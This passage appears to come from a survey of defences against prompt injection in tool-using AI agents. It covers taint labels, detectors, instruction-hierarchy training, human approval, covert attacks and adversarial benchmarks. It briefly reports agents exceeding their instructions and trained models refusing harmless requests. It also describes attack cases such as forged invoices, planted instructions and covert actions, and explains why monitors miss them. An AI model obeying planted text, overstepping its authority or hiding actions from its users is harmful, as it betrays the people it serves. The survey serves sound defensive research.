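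PACE shows that much can depend on how a system overrides its labels. For each proposed call, software freezes the arguments, records in a graph where each came from, and lists the effects the call would have. A path check then looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. An authority check compares the effects with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request. Text the agent reads cannot widen those permissions. Li and colleagues tested a version in which a call blocked by the path check can still go ahead if the authority check approves it. They also describe a stricter version with mathematical guarantees, but did not test it.

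Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna, it cut the success rate of the worst group of attacks from 100 to 8.1 per cent, while task completion fell from 73.8 to 72.1 per cent. Li and colleagues also switched parts of PACE on and off in a smaller set of cases with Qwen-3.8-27B.

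| Percentage | No defence | Path check only | Authority check only | Full PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks succeeding | 37.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 76.8 | 13.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| AgentDyn attacks succeeding | 25.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 66.7 | 0 | 36.7 | 33.3 |

The path check alone stopped every attack in these two benchmarks, but it also blocked nearly all of the agent's work. The authority check stopped almost as many attacks and let the agent do much more of its work. PACE's good results therefore seem to come mainly from limiting the agent to what the user asked for, much as Progent does, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination showed no security benefit over a simpler version. The AgentDyn figures also show a larger loss of utility than the headline results, in which PACE never lost more than three points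 on a full benchmark.

Other proposals try to make labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe, but did not use, a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone so it can carry a less restrictive label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each source. Both would let agents do more, but they replace a fixed rule with an estimate that an attacker might influence. Microsoft is considering labels that become less restrictive when software condenses a long context. That would be risky if the model writes the condensed version, because a summary can preserve a planted instruction in new words.

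### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A plan written in advance works best when the steps don't depend on what the documents contain. It suits a task like sending Priya a summary of three emails, because the emails affect only the text of the message. It works less well for completing today's items on a to-do list, because the agent must read the list to find out which tools it needs.

Costa and colleagues found that the steps of AgentDojo's tasks depended on the data in 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks, but in 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks. In many banking tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of these by design, because its label check treats a payment requested in an untrusted file the same way whether or not the user wanted it.

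CaMeL did worst on AgentDyn, where it completed no tasks with two of the three models Li and colleagues tested and 3.8 per cent with the third. Unprotected agents completed between 63 and 75 per cent.

An agent that avoids untrusted text can also make worse decisions. In one banking task, the user asked FIDES to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner saw the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which software had hidden because they were untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. The label rules allowed this because the planner had used only trusted facts.

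*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes letting a sub-agent that has read untrusted data keep calling tools, but its labels restrict which calls it can make. After reading an invoice, for example, it could look up the supplier but not pay it. This gives agents more freedom than a reading model with no tools, but the most consequential step still needs authority from elsewhere.

### Data that misleads without giving an order

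Both CaMeL and FIDES protect the choice of tool better than the information passed to the tool. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model produce an empty summary. Every label check passes, and the agent sends the right person a useless message.

The planted text need not contain an instruction. Kim and colleagues use the term "malicious data injection" for false values that cause harm when an agent relies on them, such as an attacker's figure in a financial transaction. If the museum asks its agent to pay a shipper's invoice, the agent plans to read the invoice and make the payment. If the invoice is forged with a different account number, the agent follows the same plan but sends the money to a thief. A policy can require the account number to come from a trusted source, such as the museum's list of suppliers. The agent then cannot pay a new supplier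 until an employee adds it to the list. This is probably a good rule for payments, but it would be tiresome to apply to every date and price.

Labels also show only that a source could have influenced a call, and an investigator usually wants to know whether it did. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint to answer this from an agent's logs after a run has finished. It looks for three forms of influence:

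- content from a source that reappears in a tool call, perhaps paraphrased
- a source that changes which tool the agent calls, without any of its text appearing in the call
- content that the agent saves and uses in a later session.

NeuroTaint first compares the wording and meaning of the suspect source with those of the tool call. If it finds no match, it gives a language model the agent's history with that source replaced by neutral text. The model then predicts whether the agent would still have made the call, without the agent being rerun.

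Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 cases in 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, where the maximum is 1 and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. FIDES scored 0.522, missing 92 of the 200 cases in which a source had influenced a call and raising false alarms in 106 of the 200 cases without such influence.

The comparison is unfair to FIDES in two ways. FIDES is designed to block a call when harmful influence is possible, so a warning that counts as a false alarm on TaintBench may be intentional. It also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it did not recognise the tools there. On InjecAgent, an established benchmark, FIDES and NeuroTaint performed almost equally. NeuroTaint cannot replace FIDES, because it reports on an email only after the agent has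 sent it.

### Rooms and handovers between agents

When one agent reports to another, it has to pass on the label with the report. In *OMNI-LEAK*, a database agent paraphrased a planted instruction so well that a stronger orchestrator failed to detect it. A label does not depend on wording, so it would still have marked the report as untrusted and restricted the Social Security numbers in it to privileged users. The rule on recipients would then have blocked an email to the attacker.

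Several recent systems carry labels across such boundaries. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies them whenever agents exchange messages or retrieve stored text, and does not let a model remove a label by explaining why the data is safe. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, stores labels with files, so a planted instruction saved in a file would still be marked untrusted when an agent opened it in a later session. However, programs outside the agent's sandbox can change the labels, and *Flowsh* assumes that the user's computer is otherwise safe. NeuroTaint saves labels with an agent's memory and missed only two of 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents, but it detects them after the event. The isolated model in Microsoft's version of FIDES answers a single question at a time, and Microsoft has not yet extended it to sub-agents that hold a longer exchange.

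In shared rooms, these systems must also determine whose requests to trust. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, treats every user message as trusted. In the *LivePI* attacks, OpenClaw gave strangers' messages the role of user, so FIDES would have labelled a stranger's request for a transfer as trusted and let it through. PACE derives its permissions from an authenticated request, which helps only if the software that authenticates the request also checks what each member of the room may ask for.

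Costa and colleagues show that a trust label $W$ can list everyone who may have contributed to an item. When two items are combined, the new label lists the contributors to both, so $W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y)$. A gate could then run a tool only if everyone in $W$ had the right to command it. A stranger's message would add the stranger to $W$ and block the transfer. But while that message remained in the context, it would also block a transfer the owner wanted, so the agent would need a separate context for each person's requests.

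Secrecy labels suit chat rooms better. If one of the two museum employees with access to salaries asks about staff costs, the agent can read the salary folder, but only those two people may read the answer, so the software would block a reply to the whole room and allow a private one. Costa and colleagues say their rule could cover group chats, but they tested it on AgentDojo's single-user tasks.

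Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, come closer to testing this with personal agents that hold private information and receive requests from other people. In one attack, a woman seeking her former husband's medical diagnosis asks an agent that knows it to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent treats this as ordinary collaboration and enters the diagnosis. Their defence, FlowSeal, labels each sensitive record with its owner and, from outside the agent's context, checks every attempt to write or share. It reduced leaks in attacks of this kind from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent, and kept them between 0 and 3.3 per cent across all eight attacks tested. Agents completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, against 75.9 per cent with the best alternative.

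FlowSeal still relies on a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, although that model does not see the conversation. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider, so their system covers data belonging to several people but not instructions from people with different rights.

None of these studies tested an agent that takes instructions from everyone in a chat room while also reading untrusted documents and passing work to other agents. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogued the benchmarks for tracing what agents do and found none that covered the complete chain from source to outcome. They list tracking data through memory and between agents among the open problems.

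## Filters, model training and human approval

Strict rules on permissions and data work badly when a user wants an agent to take instructions from a document, such as meeting minutes. Developers therefore also use controls that make a successful injection less likely but do not rule it out. They mark outside text, screen it with detectors, train models to rank instructions by source, and ask people to approve risky actions.

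### Marking outside text as data

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways to mark outside text so that a model could tell it apart from the developer's instructions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the mark appears throughout the text. Encoding converts the text into another notation, such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads. With each method, the developer explains the mark in the instructions and tells the model not to obey the marked text.

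Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 documents with a planted command to reply with one particular word. Without a defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the command more than half the time when summarising. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse at ordinary language tasks when the text was encoded, although GPT-4 could handle encoded text. The researchers advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them. For datamarking, they suggest a new random mark for each request. If the mark has $k$ characters from a set of $N$, an attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing it.

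When spotlighting was introduced, it was unclear why it worked. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a later version that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. It concludes that the markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted command. If so, spotlighting works more by garbling known attacks than by showing the model where text came from, and an attack that survives garbling would get through.

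### What a detector's error rates mean

A detector is usually a small classifier that scores each tool result before the agent reads it. It flags any result that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on the kind of text agents receive. Liu collected harmless tool results by replaying the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and then added planted attacks. A third test, BIPIA, consisted of emails, tables and programming answers. To compare detection rates, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of the harmless text in that test. The table shows results for five of the detectors, in per cent.

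| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged, default threshold | AgentDojo tasks blocked, default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
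| Horizon-Labs | 0 | 0 | 82.2 | 100 | 37.7 |

A filter's good score on one test is a poor guide to how it will do on another. PIGuard came first on BIPIA, after training on 1,116 BIPIA examples, but nearly last on AgentDojo. Its training data also included most of the attack texts Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of those it had seen in training and 55.8 per cent of those it had not. Horizon-Labs led both agent tests without having seen any of their attacks, because its training data had the same form as the test data.

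Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let $h$ be the share of messages that are hostile, $d$ the share of hostile messages the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless messages it flags. The chance that a flagged message is hostile is

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,h}{d\,h + f\,(1-h)}.$$

Suppose the museum's agent reads 10,000 messages in a month, ten of them hostile, and screens them with Prompt Guard 2 at the 1 per cent threshold. With a detection rate of $d = 0.694$ and a false-positive rate of $f = 0.01$, the detector catches about seven of the ten hostile messages. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 6.5 per cent of its warnings point to hostile messages. In one of Liu's AgentDojo tests, PIGuard at its default threshold caught 73 per cent of attacks but flagged 20 per cent of harmless results.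 At those rates, it would also catch about seven of the museum's hostile messages, but it would raise about 2,000 false alarms.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If each result has an independent 1 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, an agent that reads 100 results has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A system that stops at every alarm would fail to finish most tasks of that length.

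Detectors can flag even plain, harmless text. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. More predictably, the defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless retrievals, mostly technical documents containing commands.

Liu's detection rates are optimistic because the thresholds were set on the same harmless text used for scoring and the attacks did not adapt to the detectors. Nearly every detector also missed most planted requests for an unrelated but harmless task.

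Software can keep text that a detector flags. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a detector adds a warning and passes the text on to the agent. A false alarm therefore does very little harm, but the agent still reads any attack the detector catches.

### Training models to rank instructions

Early telephone networks sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices, and some callers made free calls by playing the tones. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Language models have no separate channel for instructions, as Hines and colleagues point out, but training can imitate one.

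In *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), software put instructions and outside data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved markers, and deleted any copies of the markers from the data. The researchers then trained models to ignore extra instructions in the data part. Every handwritten attack tested succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. Attack text that an algorithm had optimised against a Llama model still succeeded 58 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent.

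In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system messages priority over user messages and to give tool results the lowest priority. In some training examples, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels and taught the model to follow every part. In others, a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher-level one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. The trained model was more resistant to attacks, including kinds missing from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

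Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express OpenAI's current ranking, which also includes developer messages, as a rule. Let $S_0$ be all possible responses and $L_i$ those that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting down from the top:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap L_i \;\text{ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise }\; S_i = S_{i-1}.$$

The model follows a lower-level instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. Read literally, this rule would not stop the meeting assistant from ordering lunch, because doing so does not conflict with a request for a summary. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result, but then the assistant could not deal with outstanding items when the user wanted it to.

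Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model searched for messages that would make it break those rules. They included tasks in which the PIN was not secret and refusing counted as a failure. Without those tasks, the model's average helpfulness score fell from 77 to 61 per cent. Training raised the model's rate of resisting attacks on OpenAI's internal injection test from 44 to 100 per cent. However, that test used fixed attacks, and paid attackers who could revise their attempts still succeeded in 11.7 per cent of the rule-keeping tasks, down from 36.2 per cent.

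Training against injection can also damage an agent in ways that attack tests do not reveal. *SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For an input $x$ containing a planted instruction, $y_u$ answers the user and $y_a$ answers the attacker. The term $r(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer $y$, and training minimises a loss that compares the two answers:

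$$r(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_u) - r(y_a)]\big).$$

Here $p$ is the probability under the model being trained, $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the comparison. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer the user and less likely to answer the attacker.

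*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B. No AgentDojo attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent. SecAlign's training examples nearly always had the planted instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's context was often the user's request. The researchers varied the position and used the original model's own answers as training examples. The new version completed 84.5 per cent of tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.7 per cent on the original model. The gain in completed tasks was specific to Llama-3.3-70B. On Qwen3.6-27B, attack success fell from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent and task completion fell from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent.

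All these methods depend on software labelling each message correctly. Chen and colleagues say their method offers no protection when the agent must work out for itself which part of its input to follow. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that training gives more influence to anything with a privileged label, including text given that label by mistake. In the *LivePI* rooms, OpenClaw labelled strangers' messages as user messages, so better training could have made the models more likely to follow them.

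### What a person sees before approving

Software can also pause before a risky tool call and ask a person to approve it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask only whether to allow an action, while others show a plan, the changes to a file, or an explanation of the risk. Most show the raw command on a single line.

A raw command shown for approval can hide its effects from the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent run every action without asking. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

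Suppose the museum's agent asks to send "agreement_final.pdf" to an outside address. An employee in a hurry would probably agree. The request would be far more useful if it explained that the file is one lender's loan agreement, that the address belongs to another lender, and that the employee had asked the agent to send only delivery dates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly recommends that a request restate what the user wanted, show the exact action and its combined consequences, and make claims the reviewer can check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) would also have the request state whether the action can be undone. Ordinary software should supply these facts where possible, because an agent that has followed planted text may also describe its action misleadingly.

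Even good permission requests fail if there are too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks and answered permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

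The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. The experiment also supported a product change that Anthropic was announcing. However, Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the result. Users approved 97 per cent of individual permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, and most individual requests are harmless, but the gap suggests that users pay more attention when they are asked fewer, more detailed questions. The result also casts doubt on any test that, like *LivePI*, counts a call as stopped once it goes to a reviewer.

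Users can reduce approval requests by permitting a type of action in advance, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that such a permission may not fit a later situation.

Claude Code's classifier, the alternative Anthropic prefers, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not tool results or the agent's explanations, so neither planted text nor the agent's arguments can influence it directly. It also checks assignments to sub-agents before they take on a user's authority. In Anthropic's tests, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified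 the action as approved by the user.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

### Attacks that the final reply does not reveal

If nobody stops a harmful call, the user might still notice it in the agent's answer. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often the answer gives no sign of the attack. They divided the attack success rate into a covert part, where the final reply does not mention the attacker's task or its effects, and an overt part, where it does:

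$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{covert success rate} + \text{overt success rate}.$$

The researchers tested four models on 949 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo, with five kinds of attack and five defences. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply disclosed the attack, and checked its judgements against those of another model and human reviewers.

The replies tended to describe whatever the agent had done last. Among 2,087 successful attacks of existing kinds, the agent stopped straight after the attacker's task in 71 per cent of the overt ones, and went back to the user's task before stopping in 68 per cent of the covert ones. The researchers then designed an attack to encourage the agent to go back to the user's task. The table gives this attack's total success rate, followed by the covert part, both in per cent.

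| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Detector | Check of each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 / 36.0 | 56.3 / 36.6 | 12.4 / 7.6 | 11.2 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5 / 23.8 | 37.1 / 26.8 | 7.5 / 5.2 | 5.2 / 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 / 17.9 | 36.3 / 15.4 | 9.1 / 6.0 | 4.0 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8 / 38.5 | 47.8 / 40.2 | 6.6 / 4.6 | 20.2 / 17.9 |

An attack's total success rate does not predict how visible it will be. On Llama-3.3-70B, an older attack succeeded in 32.1 per cent of runs, almost as often as the new one, but it succeeded covertly in only 2.6 per cent.

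Delimiters made little difference to the total, which supports Hines and colleagues' advice not to rely on them. The detector, ProtectAI v2, did much better, but in Liu's tests it would have blocked 69 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The last column shows Task Shield, which checks whether each proposed call serves the user's request. It stopped most attacks, but 74 to 96 per cent of those that got past it were covert, compared with 47 to 80 per cent without a defence. Users would therefore have little chance of catching the attacks it missed.

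Lee and colleagues tested single requests to older models and judged only the final reply. A user who watched each step or continued the conversation might notice more. An owner should look for attacks in a log of tool calls, because software can record the calls regardless of what the agent reports.

### Combining imperfect controls

Two controls that miss different attacks can let far fewer through together than either does alone. If the first misses a share $m_1$ of attacks, the second misses a share $m_2$, and their errors are independent, a share $m_1 m_2$ gets past both. Under that assumption, a detector that misses 30 per cent and a classifier that misses 10 per cent would together miss 3 per cent.

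Errors are rarely independent, because wording that fools one model may fool another. Guo and colleagues added several safeguards to their trained model and found that most helped little against fixed attacks, and some made it less robust. One safeguard, which used a second copy of the model to check answers, reduced the paid attackers' success rate from 11.7 to 7.1 per cent, but a copy is likely to share many of the original's weaknesses. Errors in Anthropic's arrangement are more likely to be independent, because its detector reads the incoming text and its action classifier does not.

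The layered structure of agent systems is another reason to use several controls. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a detector that screens new documents would not find an instruction already saved in the agent's memory. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that protecting individual components is not enough.

These controls can also help where strict rules do little. A permission to send email applies whether the advice is good or planted by a seller, and a trust label applies equally to every request in the minutes. A well-trained model, a detector or an attentive employee can sometimes distinguish legitimate content from planted content.

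Filters, training and approval stop attacks only some of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, and sending the museum 100 emails costs almost nothing. A rule that the agent can pay only accounts on the supplier list blocks every payment to any other account, however persuasive the email. The museum should use such rules for payments and salaries, and rely on filters, training and approval for the correspondence it has to keep open to strangers.

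## Testing tool use against an adversary

The museum would have to test its mix of strict rules and imperfect filters before relying on it. Published tests differ in what the attacker may do, what counts as a success and how researchers check for it, and these choices can change a result severalfold.

### How a test is built

A test case has four parts:

- a legitimate task, such as summarising a shipping firm's quote
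- a place where hostile content enters, such as the file containing the quote
- a forbidden outcome involving a tool, such as an email that sends the exhibition budget to an outsider
- a check of what happened.

The forbidden outcome should be something software can recognise, such as a message in the mail log to an outside address with the budget attached, because people may disagree about whether an agent behaved suspiciously.

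Suppose testers run $N$ attacks and, separately, $M$ ordinary tasks with the defence switched on. Let $s_i$ be 1 if attack $i$ produced the forbidden outcome and 0 if not, and let $b_j$ be 1 if the agent completed ordinary task $j$. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{benign utility} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} b_j.$$

An agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score for resisting attacks and zero for utility, so testers need both scores. Some testers also measure how often the agent finishes the user's task while hostile content is present.

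### Simulated and live tools

Most researchers simulate the tools because simulations are cheap, repeatable and harmless. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) ran 460 trials in about 25 minutes for 36 US cents. *LivePI*, which used working accounts and a real wallet, took far more preparation but could confirm that a message had left the mailbox.

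Simulation can also make attacks look more effective than they are. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that included tool-use and programming scenarios. In the tool-use scenarios, a language model or prepared text supplied the tool results, and attacks succeeded 4.82 per cent of the time. The organisers built the programming scenarios from real transcripts and code repositories, and attacks on these succeeded 2.51 per cent of the time. The organisers suspect that realism explains part of the gap, although the two groups of scenarios also involved different harmful actions.

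### Software checks and model judges

The most direct check compares the agent's tool calls, or their effects, with the forbidden outcome. Even this can give wrong results, and Rashidi found two bugs before publishing. The first counted an attack as successful if the attacker's target appeared anywhere in the record and the agent had used any action tool for any reason, which produced five false successes. The second kept the planted text from reaching the agent in five combinations of task and position, which would have made the agent look resistant to text it never received. Testers can catch such errors by including a few cases whose results they already know.

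Researchers often have a language model judge outcomes that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether the agent's reply hid what it had done. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attack text can mislead such a judge just as it misleads an agent. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Dziemian and colleagues combined the two methods. In 32 of their 41 scenarios, software checked for the harmful tool call and a model then scored the agent's final reply. Seven scenarios used only the software check and two used only the model. The judging model did not receive the planted text, so the text could not influence it directly.

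### From InjecAgent to recurring contests

InjecAgent (2024) was an early benchmark for agents with tools. Each of its 1,054 cases puts prewritten attack text in the first tool result. GPT-4 followed the planted instructions 24 per cent of the time.

AgentDojo, from the same year, added ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces so that researchers could measure utility and security together. Software inspects the simulated mailbox, bank account or calendar after each run. This made it a convenient standard for comparing defences, but its original attacks are also fixed and public.

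In 2025, the Agent Red Teaming competition invited the public to write the attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes widespread violations of the policies agents were supposed to follow, and its authors released a benchmark from the competition. With support from AI developers and the British and American governments, the security company Gray Swan then organised the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The arena had run six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI company Reflection.

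| Test | Source of the attacks | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Researchers, in advance | The agent uses a tool for the attacker |
| AgentDojo | Researchers, in advance | The simulated environment shows that the attacker's goal was met |
| Agent Red Teaming | Contest participants | The agent breaks a policy it was given |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Contest participants | Usually a harmful tool call and a reply that conceals it |
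| Siren AgentDojo | A model that revises failed attacks | The agent completes the attacker's task |

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes Siren AgentDojo, a variant of AgentDojo. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 malicious ones to make 949 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the attacker and may revise its text until it succeeds or has made six attempts. The scoring uses fixed rules to check whether the agent completed the attacker's task and whether it completed the user's.

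#### What a contest's success rate means

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weak and not statistically significant.

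These low percentages depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. The published rates divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2 per cent across all models. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8 per cent.

The concealment requirement also lowers the attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16 per cent of the time, but the judge found that the final reply concealed it in only about half of those cases. A museum whose budget was leaked to a stranger would count that as a failure even if the agent had mentioned it.

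A third measure is the number of scenarios in which participants broke a model at least once. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, although it resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn. They reason that participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But the rates include beginners' failed attempts, and a skilled attacker with more time could do better than the average participant. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off separate filters, so the contest tested models rather than finished products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan has since started a three-week bug bounty for attacks on production agents,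 including the software around the model.

### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

A fixed set of attacks shows how a model handles existing text. Developers can train the model against that text or adjust a filter until it catches every example, but a real attacker can change the text after each failure.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, tested attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing AgentDojo attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. New attacks written for the test raised the figure to 81 per cent. The model was the same in both cases, so the lower figure mostly reflected the weakness of the existing attacks.

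Nasr and colleagues applied the same idea to 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which a person or an automated search tailors to each defence. The table lists the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the defences most relevant to agents.

| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attacks succeeding |
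|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96 |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90 |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71 |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the defence |

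AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign. PIGuard was the most resistant of the detectors, but some of that resistance may come from its many false alarms, which Liu found.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on their attackers' computing power and let their automated search see each detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally could not. Their results therefore show that these defences can be broken, but don't establish how much a typical criminal would have to spend to do it. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a contest, with limited information and feedback, and they broke every defence they faced. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the participants collectively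 succeeded every time. This does not show that a typical participant was better than the search, because 500 people make many more kinds of attempt than one program.

#### Attacks collected from weaker models

A fixed set of attacks can also be easy for a model to resist because the attacks were developed against weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful contest attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44 to 81 per cent across the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

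For safety, the organisers published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. A company that tested one of those closed models with the public set would therefore expect an attack success rate near zero. The organisers offer tests with the full set on request.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares different models as attackers against the same defender, Gemini 4 Argon, with the same stored strategies. Models that did better on another cybersecurity test also tended to be better attackers. An unchanged defence can therefore become less effective when attackers gain access to a better model.

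#### Adaptive tests of controls outside the model

Detectors and MELON work outside the agent's model, but they still depend on how a model responds to attack text. PACE, which checks the effects of each tool call against the user's request, gives an attacker less to exploit. In a small adaptive search, Li and colleagues tried to make an agent take 30 actions outside the user's authority, but it took none of them.

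This is encouraging, but 30 targets is a small sample. If attacks could succeed on 10 per cent of such targets, a test of 30 would still produce no successes about 4 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues were also testing their own defence on the type of action it is meant to block. The result doesn't cover harmful actions within the user's authority, such as paying a forged invoice.

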